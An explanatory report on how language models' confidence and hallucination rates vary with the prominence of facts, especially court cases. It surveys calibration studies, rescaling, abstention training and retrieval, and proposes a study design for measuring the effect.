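Net scores have risen sharply in a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero, and the best scored 13. Changing the questions has since lowered most scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise from 13 to 54.

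A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question it didn't know the answer to. The published rates also combine well-known and obscure facts, so a model with a rate of 11% might guess equally rarely on both, or make nearly all its guesses about obscure facts.

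## How can a study separate obscurity from difficulty?

Language models are less accurate on obscure cases, and they tend to be more overconfident where they are less accurate. A study that finds more overconfidence about obscure cases may therefore have found only that those cases are hard. To learn whether obscurity itself matters, researchers have to control for accuracy.

### Overconfidence without obscurity

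Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, showed the effect of difficulty in a test where no fact was more obscure than another. They gave eleven models a person's sex and current age and asked at what age the person would die. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supplied the true probabilities.

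In the hardest version, where the guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and their true chance of being right was 9.6%. In the easiest, where it had to be within twenty years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and their true chance of being right was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, and their confidence rose by 46 points between the two versions while their chance of being right rose by 82.

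Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it as regression to the mean, in which confidence changes less than accuracy does because it is a noisy signal of accuracy. The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For every 10-point drop in the best possible guess's chance of being right, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in reasoning models and 7.3 in the others.

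The expected calibration error (ECE) has the same problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) that if a model gives every answer the same confidence q and its accuracy a is lower, its ECE is q − a. A model that is always 80% confident has an ECE of 0.20 where it is right 60% of the time and 0.60 where it is right 20% of the time, although its confidence is the same. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (correlation −0.67).

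One of their remedies is to reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other model's. The same method works for prominence bands. In an invented example, a model is right on 60% of famous cases and 20% of obscure ones. In both bands, its mean confidence is 80% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. Its overconfidence gap is 8 points for famous cases and 36 for obscure ones. If each right answer about a famous case counts as a third of an answer and each wrong one as two, accuracy on famous cases falls to 20% and their gap rises to 36 points, so the whole difference in the gap came from accuracy.

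But reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives half of its answers about famous cases with 90% confidence and the other half with 30%, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence. Reweighting these answers from 60% to 20% accuracy gives a mean confidence of 45%, so the model seems overconfident by 25 points. The method therefore shows whether the model's confidence in right and wrong answers is the same in both bands, but not whether the model is calibrated in each.

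### The same questions in African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares English with 16 African languages and tries several ways of accounting for difficulty. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions that professionals translated from English. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters averaged about 69% right in English and 35% in the African languages. Their token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones much better in English, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.60 in the African languages.

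The English questions may have been easier for the models, or the models' confidence may have been weaker in the African languages. To find out, Grimbly scored the difficulty of each English question by how often other models got it wrong, and then changed which English questions to compare with. These are the differences when the difficulty scores come from the other models in the study:

| English questions used | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
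|---|---|
| All | −0.216 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy matches African accuracy | +0.024 |
| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.048 |
| Compared within ten groups of equal English difficulty | −0.157 |

Matching accuracy made the gap almost disappear because the models' confidence also poorly predicts whether their answers are correct on hard English questions. On the hardest tenth of English questions, ranked by a difficulty score from 5,226 older models, the AUROC was only 0.54.

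Grimbly also discarded right English answers at random until the accuracies matched, which left the gap at about −0.22. AUROC compares the confidence of right and wrong answers, so removing some right answers at random doesn't change it on average. The smaller share of right answers therefore did not create the gap by itself. The gap shrank in the other comparisons because they drew more heavily on different questions.

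Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained among questions of equal English difficulty, depending on the difficulty score and the weights. But this comparison did not equalize accuracy, and in the four easiest groups the models were still 46 to 56 points less accurate in the African languages. Across groups, the AUROC gap closely followed the accuracy gap (r = 0.86) and was near zero where the accuracies were equal. Grimbly concludes that the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or from questions being harder for a model in an African language, and recommends publishing both the raw gap and an adjusted one.

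### Matching famous and obscure cases

The same approach could work for prominence, but a question about the herring roe case has no matching question about a famous case, the way a question in Swahili has an English original. Its difficulty score therefore has to come from the case itself, as the share of other models that name the wrong author for it. Researchers could then sort famous and obscure cases into groups of equal difficulty and compare confidence within each group.

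If a study grouped cases by difficulty, the easy group would contain few obscure cases, and the famous cases in the hard group would mostly be half-known ones such as *Celotex*. Each group needs enough obscure and famous cases, or the study will be comparing a handful of unusual cases.

Picking the hardest famous cases would also pick those with tempting wrong answers, such as a case better known for its dissent than for its majority opinion. This happened with the English questions when Grimbly scored difficulty by the errors of the other tested models. A larger set of ten models got only 16% of the hardest tenth right, although random guessing would get 25%. The AUROC was 0.37, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The ECE for the African languages was 0.19 higher than for all the English questions but 0.09 lower than for the hardest English questions. A study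 of court cases that matched famous and obscure cases only on accuracy could similarly conclude that models are better calibrated on obscure cases.

The choice of models for the difficulty score also matters. Models similar to the one being tested share its mistakes, so using them can overcorrect for difficulty, while very different or much older models may undercorrect. Using both kinds, as Grimbly did, gives a range of estimates.

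### Other differences between famous and obscure cases

Famous cases also differ from obscure ones in ways that have nothing to do with how well known they are:

| Difference | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Age | PageRank favors older cases, while models make the most mistakes on the oldest and newest | Rank each case only against others from the same decade |
| Court | The reporter in a citation reveals the level of the court, and some levels have many more judges | Analyze each level separately |
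| Length of the opinion | A long opinion contains more text to quote and usually more citations, so a guess is likelier to match something | Compare opinions of similar length |
| Clues in the name or date | The year narrows the list of justices, and a party's name can point to a state | Measure how often the clues alone produce the right answer |
| Few possible answers | Lucky guesses hide differences in knowledge | Ask for names, years or page numbers |

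Among the tasks that Dahl and colleagues used, an opinion's length matters most for quoting it and naming a case it cites. Length should matter less for identifying the author, since the author's name may appear only once even in a long opinion.

If a model can recall whether the court affirmed or reversed in 60% of famous cases and 10% of obscure ones, and guesses at random on the rest, it will be right on 80% of the famous cases and 55% of the obscure ones. Guessing therefore shrinks a 50-point difference in recall to a 25-point difference in accuracy. The model's confidence also can't sensibly fall below 50%, which limits how far it can track prominence.

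Models tend to guess well-known names, such as those of famous justices, which can also raise their accuracy on famous cases. Abdallah and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions whose right answer was "None of the Above". The models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

### Does the question test memory?

If a case's prominence affects how well a model remembers it, the effect should appear only in questions that need memory. Disguising the case is one way to check whether a question needs it. In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, from May 2025, Chuck Arvin tested whether models had memorized the answers to CaseHOLD, the test in which a model reads a passage and picks the holding of the case it cites. Arvin had GPT-4o mini rewrite each passage with invented case names, numbers and courts but keep the legal reasoning. The typical rewrite changed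 about 10% of the text.

GPT-4o scored 0.744 on the original passages and 0.728 on the disguised ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It gave the same answer to both versions 88% of the time. This suggests it mostly answered from the passages and did not need to remember the cases, though Arvin calls the result inconclusive. The rewriting left the five holdings to choose from and about 90% of each passage unchanged, so a model could still have recognized some of the text. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's answers for no clear reason. A useful comparison would reword the passages just as much but keep the real names.

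For a study of prominence, the useful measure is how much accuracy drops in each prominence band when the names are changed. If a model gets the answer from the passage, accuracy should drop little in any band. If it relies on memorized holdings, accuracy should drop more for famous cases, which it is more likely to have memorized. On a question that can only be answered from memory, such as who wrote an opinion, changing the names should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing in every band.

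A task that does not ask for stored facts can also serve as a control. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, asked eight open models why one scientific paper cites another, such as for background or a method. In one version, the models saw only the two papers' author lists. If they had recognized famous papers and remembered how others use them, they should have done better on highly cited ones. But citation count was almost unrelated to correctness, with rank correlations of −0.02 and 0.04 on two sets of papers. In the larger set, accuracy ranged only from 37% to 44% across four groups of papers sorted by citation count.

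This fits the idea that fame helps only when a model has stored the answer, but the evidence is weak. With author lists alone, the models did worse than a program that always gives the most common label, so they had little skill for fame to improve. Bezerra and Amancio also note that their test sets contain few extremely famous papers. The 11,728 predictions in the larger set come from eight models answering the same 1,466 questions, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

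Court opinions allow a better control, because researchers could paste the opinion into the question and ask who wrote it. Accuracy should then be close to 100% in every band. If it were lower for obscure cases, something other than memory, such as badly scanned text, would be making those cases harder.

### A protocol for court cases

In a full study, researchers could start by asking language models who wrote the majority opinion in Supreme Court cases. They can use the Caselaw Access Project's raw PageRank scores to rank each case against others from the same court and decade, with uncited cases at the bottom.

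Bands of equal size would group the famous cases with many ordinary ones. *Beyond Questions* avoided this problem by making each band larger than the one above it and drawing 200 entities from each. For the Supreme Court, the bands could be the top 2% of cases in each decade, the next 8%, the next 20%, the next 30% and the bottom 40%. In a network of about 26,700 cases, the top band would contain about 530, and the study would use nearly all of that band.

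Each real case also needs an invented twin with the same court and year, and party names taken from other cases of that decade. A model can't know who wrote an opinion that doesn't exist, but it can guess from the same clues. The share of twins for which it names the real case's author shows how accurate guessing alone is in each band. Its answers about the twins also show how confident it is without knowledge of the case. If it is equally confident about obscure real cases, its confidence probably comes from the form of the question.

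The model should answer every question twice, once with permission to say "I don't know" and once without. The first run measures how often the model abstains, and the second provides an answer and a confidence for every case. Without the second run, a model that declines most obscure cases would be tested only on the obscure cases it knows best, and its confidence on obscure cases would look more reliable than it is.

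The study should measure confidence in the same answer in two ways, by repeated sampling and by asking the model for a percentage. In Grimbly's study, the prompts for token probability and stated confidence led to the same choice on only 73% of the African questions. The researchers should therefore fix the answer first and then ask the model how likely it is to be right.

How a study presents an answer also affects the model's confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. Stated percentages are also coarse. In the life-expectancy test, models without reasoning gave a multiple of five 91% of the time.

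For each band, the study should report accuracy, mean confidence, the overconfidence gap, AUROC and the abstention rate. ECE alone is not enough, because it can be near zero even when nearly all the answers are wrong. AUROC is undefined if a model gets everything right or everything wrong in a band, which could easily happen with the most obscure cases.

### The regression test

The figures for each band describe how confidence changes with prominence, but they don't settle whether it changes enough. A regression can test this directly by asking whether prominence still helps to predict a right answer once the model's confidence is known:

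logit P(correct) = a + b × logit(confidence) + g × prominence

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Prominence can run from 0 for the bottom band to 1 for the top band. If a = 0, b = 1 and g = 0, the model is calibrated in every band.

If g = 0, answers with the same confidence are equally likely to be right whether the case is famous or obscure. The model may still be overconfident, but the same correction would work for all cases. If g is positive, answers about famous cases are right more often than equally confident answers about obscure ones, which means the model's confidence doesn't fall enough for obscure cases. If g is negative, it falls too far.

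Here are two imaginary models with invented results for 400 famous and 400 obscure cases. Both gave 95% confidence to 300 famous cases and 100 obscure ones, and 60% confidence to the rest:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, 95% confidence | 262 of 300 right (87%) | 262 of 300 right (87%) |
| Obscure, 95% confidence | 87 of 100 right (87%) | 72 of 100 right (72%) |
| Famous, 60% confidence | 36 of 100 right (36%) | 36 of 100 right (36%) |
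| Obscure, 60% confidence | 107 of 300 right (36%) | 51 of 300 right (17%) |
| Overconfidence gap, famous | 12 points | 12 points |
| Overconfidence gap, obscure | 20 points | 38 points |
| Regression | a = −1, b = 1, g = 0 | a = −2, b = 1, g = 1 |

Both models are more overconfident about obscure cases than prominent ones. For Model A, this happens only because it gives more of its answers about obscure cases with 60% confidence, a level at which it is more overconfident than at 95%. Lowering its 95% confidence to 87% and its 60% confidence to 36% would calibrate it for both prominent and obscure cases. The same correction would leave Model B overconfident about obscure cases, because its answers about them are less accurate than its equally confident answers about prominent cases.

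The test works only if famous and obscure cases overlap in confidence. If the model were 95% confident on every famous case and 60% confident on every obscure one, the regression could not separate the effect of confidence from that of prominence.

Sampling noise can also produce a positive g. Suppose a model's true confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the researchers estimate it from ten samples. An estimate of 60% is more likely to be too low for a famous case, whose true confidence might be 70%, and too high for an obscure one, whose true confidence might be 50%. The model will then be right more often about famous cases than about obscure ones with the same estimate. Taking more samples reduces this error, and if g keeps shrinking as the number of samples grows, noise probably explains much of it. Estimates of 0% or 100% also need a small adjustment, because their logits are infinite.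 With k matches in n samples, (k + 0.5) / (n + 1) is a common choice.

Even a reliable positive g might reflect the hard-easy effect, since any sign that a question is hard would improve on confidence that responds too little to difficulty. Researchers can check by adding the difficulty score from other models:

logit P(correct) = a + b × logit(confidence) + g × prominence + h × difficulty

If g falls to about zero, the model's confidence fails to reflect obscurity only because it fails to reflect difficulty in general. If g stays positive, obscure cases have a problem that equally hard famous cases do not. That conclusion depends on a good difficulty score, because any difficulty the score leaves out will be attributed to prominence. A lawyer may not care about the distinction, since a positive g means that the same confidence percentage deserves less trust for an obscure case, whether the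 cause is obscurity itself or difficulty.

### How many cases are enough?

A g of 0.5 means, for example, that answers with equal confidence are right 70% of the time for famous cases and 59% for obscure ones. Based on Model A's results, the standard error of g would be about 0.2 with 400 cases per band, so a study would need about 500 per band to have an 80% chance of detecting a true g of 0.5 at the 5% significance level. With 200 per band, as in *Beyond Questions*, a study could reliably detect only a g of about 0.8 or more.

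Low accuracy raises the number of cases a study needs because it leaves fewer right answers. If a model were right on 20% of famous cases and 5% of obscure ones, the study would need at least 860 cases per band to detect a g of 0.5, and more if confidence differs between the bands. Low accuracy also makes AUROC estimates less precise. With 500 cases and a true AUROC of 0.7, the margin of error is about 0.06 if 20% of the answers are right and 0.12 if 5% are.

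These figures assume one answer per case. If several models or questions cover the same cases, the answers are not independent, so researchers should calculate margins of error by resampling whole cases, much as Grimbly resampled whole questions.

Five bands of 500 cases at each of three court levels make 7,500 cases. Each case needs twenty samples, two direct answers and one stated confidence, so a model would have to answer 172,500 prompts, or twice that with the invented twins. Dahl and colleagues put more than 200,000 prompts to each of their models in 2023, so a university research group could run a study of this kind.

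## Can confidence about obscure facts be repaired?

Simple corrections can bring a model's average confidence about obscure facts close to its accuracy, but most of them only make the model more cautious. A model usually has to look up obscure facts to get more of them right, and search tools are also less reliable on obscure material.

### Rescaling

The cheapest correction leaves the model alone and changes the number attached to its answers. Dahl and colleagues used Platt scaling, which takes answers already marked right or wrong and fits an S-shaped curve to them:

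corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α × raw confidence + β))

The fitting procedure picks the α and β that make corrected confidence agree best with the marks. These are the pooled calibration errors before and after:

| | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before | 0.421 | 0.190 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| ECE after | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.049 |

Llama 2's improvement came from compressing all its confidence scores into the range below 30%. Such low confidence is reasonable for a model that was usually wrong, but it is too low for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a court affirmed or reversed, because random guessing is right half the time. The pooled ECE doesn't show this problem because underconfidence on those questions cancels overconfidence on others.

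A single curve has the same weakness with prominence. It gives the same corrected confidence to all answers with the same raw confidence, so it can't raise confidence for famous cases and lower it for obscure ones when both start at the same level. For example, the imaginary model was 60% confident in every answer, but it was right on 90% of famous cases and 30% of obscure ones. Platt scaling would leave its confidence unchanged because its overall accuracy was also 60%. Fitting one curve for each prominence band would change its confidence to 90% for famous cases and 30% for obscure ones, which removes the calibration error in both bands and raises the pooled AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81.

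Dahl and colleagues' results by court suggest how much separate curves can reduce calibration error. After rescaling, GPT-4's errors for each combination of task and court average about 0.0075. One shared curve with a pooled error of 0.033 could not produce an average that low, so the researchers must have fitted a curve for each combination. When GPT-4 was asked who wrote an opinion, rescaling reduced its ECE from 0.454 to 0.003 for the Supreme Court, from 0.357 to zero for the courts of appeals and from 0.320 to 0.002 for the district courts.

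GPT-4 named the right appeals judge only about 4% of the time, so its corrected confidence must be close to 4% for nearly every name. This correctly warns a lawyer that any given name is probably wrong, but it doesn't help identify the roughly four in a hundred that are right. Platt scaling normally keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC within a band doesn't change.

Fitting a separate curve for each band also requires graded answers from every band. In a band of 200 cases with 4% accuracy, about eight answers would be right, which is enough to estimate average accuracy to within about three percentage points but hardly enough to learn which confidence levels are more accurate. The fit can also fail when every answer is wrong. When Llama 2 said that none of the real cases existed, rescaling cut its ECE to zero for the two higher courts but left it at 0.996 for the district courts.

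### Popularity as an input

Researchers can also use popularity as an input when correcting confidence, instead of fitting a curve for each band. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the chance that an answer is correct. Its inputs were the model's confidence and three Wikipedia counts: the number of language editions that cover the question's subject, the number that cover the model's answer, and the number of articles that mention both.

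They trained a separate network for each of six models on each of three topics (films, songs and basketball players), using half of the questions, and tested it on the other half. If a model got less than a quarter or more than three quarters of a topic right, they dropped answers at random until half were right. They also chose a confidence cutoff on the training half and checked how often it sorted the test answers correctly into right and wrong. The averages were:

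| Method | ECE | Mean confidence in wrong answers | Answers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.356 | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Rescaling with a rising curve of any shape | 0.038 | 30.5% | 77.1% |
| Network: confidence and the subject's popularity | 0.054 | 32.2% | 77.9% |
| Network: confidence and joint mentions | 0.051 | 26.5% | 82.6% |
| Network: confidence and all three counts | 0.050 | 25.4% | 83.7% |
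| Network: confidence and the model's own estimates of the counts | 0.049 | 31.4% | 79.0% |

Popularity contributed almost nothing to the fall in ECE from 0.356 to 0.050. The same network reached 0.052 with only the model's confidence as input, and plain rescaling did even better. But popularity did help the network separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding joint mentions raised its AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

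The subject's popularity, the closest equivalent of a case's prominence, improved the sorting by less than one point. Most of the benefit came from joint mentions, which work partly as a fact check. The film and the director Llama-3-8B named typically appeared together in 11 articles when the answer was right and in none when it was wrong. The network therefore uses information from Wikipedia that the model may lack.

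This check worked least well for basketball players, the least-known of the three subjects, because few articles mention both a player and a birthplace. With all three counts, the share of answers sorted correctly rose by 9.5 points for films but only 3.1 for players. For the herring roe case, the only document that names both the case and Judge Clifford might be the opinion itself, and a program that can find the opinion could read the judge's name from it.

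When the models estimated the counts themselves, the improvement in sorting shrank from 6.6 points to 1.9. The networks are also less well calibrated on topics they weren't trained on. In a test that kept each model's natural share of right answers, a network that used joint mentions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041 on the topic it was trained on and 0.147 on a different topic. A law firm would need answers about court cases marked right or wrong to train its own network, since one trained on films could give misleading percentages.

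### Changing the payoff

*I-CALM*, from April 2026, changes only the instructions. Under its prompt, the model must state its confidence between 0 and 1, and is told that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which is higher than the 0.4 for declining when p is above 70%. A model that declines must still give its best guess, which shows whether declining avoided a wrong answer.

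The study compared the most and least popular thirds of PopQA's questions, sorted by page views. Its error rates and point totals imply these percentages:

| Model and questions | Wrong answers among those given, no reward for declining | Wrong answers among those given, full instructions | Questions answered, full instructions | Wrong if best guesses count, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
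| GPT-5 mini, popular | 34% | 23% | 64% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini, rare | 65% | 53% | 48% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini, popular | 37% | 32% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini, rare | 65% | 57% | 40% | 80% |

The instructions reduced errors slightly more on rare facts than on popular ones. Even so, more than half of the answers the two models chose to give about rare facts were wrong. GPT-5 mini was clearly not applying the 70% threshold, because it earned about 0.18 points per rare question when declining all of them would have earned 0.40. Its calibration on the rare facts it answered also got slightly worse (ECE rose from 0.222 to 0.251).

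These instructions make the model more cautious but don't improve its knowledge. When its best guesses were counted as answers, GPT-5 mini was wrong on 70% of rare facts without a reward for declining and on 71% with the full instructions.

The size of the penalty hardly mattered. In a version without the five principles, *I-CALM* raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so that answering made sense only if the model had more than a 99% chance of being right. About 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong under either penalty.

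For GPT-5 mini, a simpler method did slightly better than the full instructions. Showing only the answers with the highest stated confidence, and as many of them as the model gave under the full instructions, produced an error rate of 32%, compared with 36% for the full instructions. For Llama-3-8B, the full instructions did better, with an error rate of 52% compared with 57%. Telling Llama-3-8B only to say "I don't know" when uncertain made it decline 99.8% of the questions, whereas three open models still supplied most of the citations in *LegalCiteBench* after a similar warning. The effect of such an instruction is hard to predict without testing it on the specific model.

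### Training models to abstain

Developers can build the payoff into training by rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. The penalty is hard to set. If a right answer earns 1 point, a model that is right with probability p scores higher by declining every question once a wrong answer loses more than p / (1 − p) points.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with school math problems. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the tipping point was a penalty of 2.34. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model declined 1% to 3% of new problems, but with four times the tipping point it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If factual questions behave the same way, a penalty harsh enough to stop guesses about obscure cases could also make a model decline questions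 about Brown.

Training can also produce a more useful balance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested a method called TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared the results on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

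| Model trained with TruthRL | PopQA: answered | PopQA: wrong among those | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 29% | 73% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 31% | 78% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 28% | 90% | 11% |

The models declined to answer far more often on PopQA than on TriviaQA, as they should. But the answers they gave on PopQA were wrong about twice as often, so they were still too willing to answer. This is only indirect evidence about obscure facts, because the two datasets differ in more than prominence.

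Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with models without this training to find out what the training had taught. They withheld the untrained models' least confident answers until both methods gave the same number of answers. TruthRL made fewer errors, but with a good confidence measure, the two methods were equally good at choosing what to withhold. About 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the untrained model had got wrong, and about 85% of the answers withheld for low confidence were wrong. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

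So they trained the models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide when to abstain. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. When both methods answered the same number of questions, this approach had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL on average. The advantage was 2.9 points on PopQA, but it came from Qwen3-8B, as the differences for the other two models roughly cancelled out. Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points. It probably made the models better at recalling facts they had already stored, since a few thousand training questions can't cover the full range of obscure facts.

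A separate checker can judge answers better than the model's own confidence does, but it can fail when the questions change. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge 8,000 of the original model's trivia answers, much as the study of missing legal holdings trained a small model to copy Jev's caution. On new TriviaQA questions, a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence accepted answers to 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The trained checker accepted answers to 31% of the questions, with 14.5% of them wrong. Training the answering model in four ways gave no consistent improvement.

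On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the same checker let through answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Under the study's scoring rule, the system would have scored higher by declining every question. Strict grading explains part of the low score, because it rejected some correct answers with unusual wording. When Terven and colleagues corrected the grades they had reviewed, the score rose but stayed negative. A checker trained on famous cases could have the same problem with obscure ones.

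A checker can't supply an answer the model doesn't have. *The Alignment Paradox* examined errors that models made with near certainty on obscure facts and found that in about 35% of Mistral-7B's errors and 19% of Qwen-8B's, the first token of the right answer was not among the model's 100 most likely candidates. For well-known facts, this happened in fewer than 8.3% of cases.

### Looking things up

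A model can answer from documents that a search program has found, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This adds knowledge, but Badhe and colleagues warn that searching for every question often lowers accuracy where the model's memory was good enough. A case's prominence could help decide when to search. Suppose a model is right on 90% of famous cases and 30% of obscure ones from memory, and on 80% of both after a search. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 60% of the time if it never searched, 80% if it always searched, and 85% if it searched only for obscure cases.

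Many systems use the model's own confidence for this decision instead. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested that approach with Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three medical tests:

| Test | Right from memory | Right with search | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
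| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence was least informative on the specialist questions, where searching helped most. The best of five corrections raised its AUROC to 0.507. Lucky guesses may partly explain this. Each specialist question has ten options, so a model that could reliably answer 5% of them and picked at random on the rest would score 14.5%, close to the measured 14.8%. Nearly two thirds of its right answers would be luck, and no confidence measure could identify them.

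Luck explains less of the result for five newer and larger models, which got between 31% and 58% of the specialist questions right. The AUROC of their stated confidence was still only 0.41 to 0.61. She and colleagues recommend always searching in fields where nobody has checked the model's calibration. Their tests varied difficulty, not prominence, but a rule based on the type of question would have worked here, because searching on every specialist question captures the whole gain of 11 points without using the model's confidence.

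A more specific measure of uncertainty may do better. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) measured how unsure a model was about the names in each step of its reasoning. The measure flagged gaps in the model's knowledge, particularly about people and things mentioned in fewer than 100 documents in the study's collection.

Search can also fail on obscure items. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes evidence that search programs that match texts by meaning do much worse than keyword search on simple questions about named entities, and cope mainly with common entities they saw in training. A model that searches therefore still needs to know when to decline, which is hard to teach by example. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that run their own searches, the refusal rate stayed at about 11% when the share of refusals in the training examples was raised from 10% to 30%.

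Commercial legal research tools combine a language model with a large legal database. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%, lower than GPT-4's. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study, puts the upper figure, for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, at more than 34%. The test had over 200 questions, including some about unsettled law and some with false premises.

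These rates can't be compared with the 58% that Dahl and colleagues found for GPT-4, because the questions and the definition of hallucination differ. In this test, a correct description of the law also counted as a hallucination if the cited source didn't support it.

Some of the errors involved very famous cases. One tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A case keeps its old citations after a court overrules it, so a search program that favored prominent cases could make this mistake more likely. Another tool accepted a false claim that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, and invented her reasons.

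Stanford HAI attributes many of the failures to trouble finding the right authority, since a case can closely match the question and still come from the wrong court or period. Questions about who wrote an opinion mostly avoid this problem. A program can find 87 F. Supp. 826 by its citation as easily as 347 U.S. 483, and the judge's name is at the top of the opinion.
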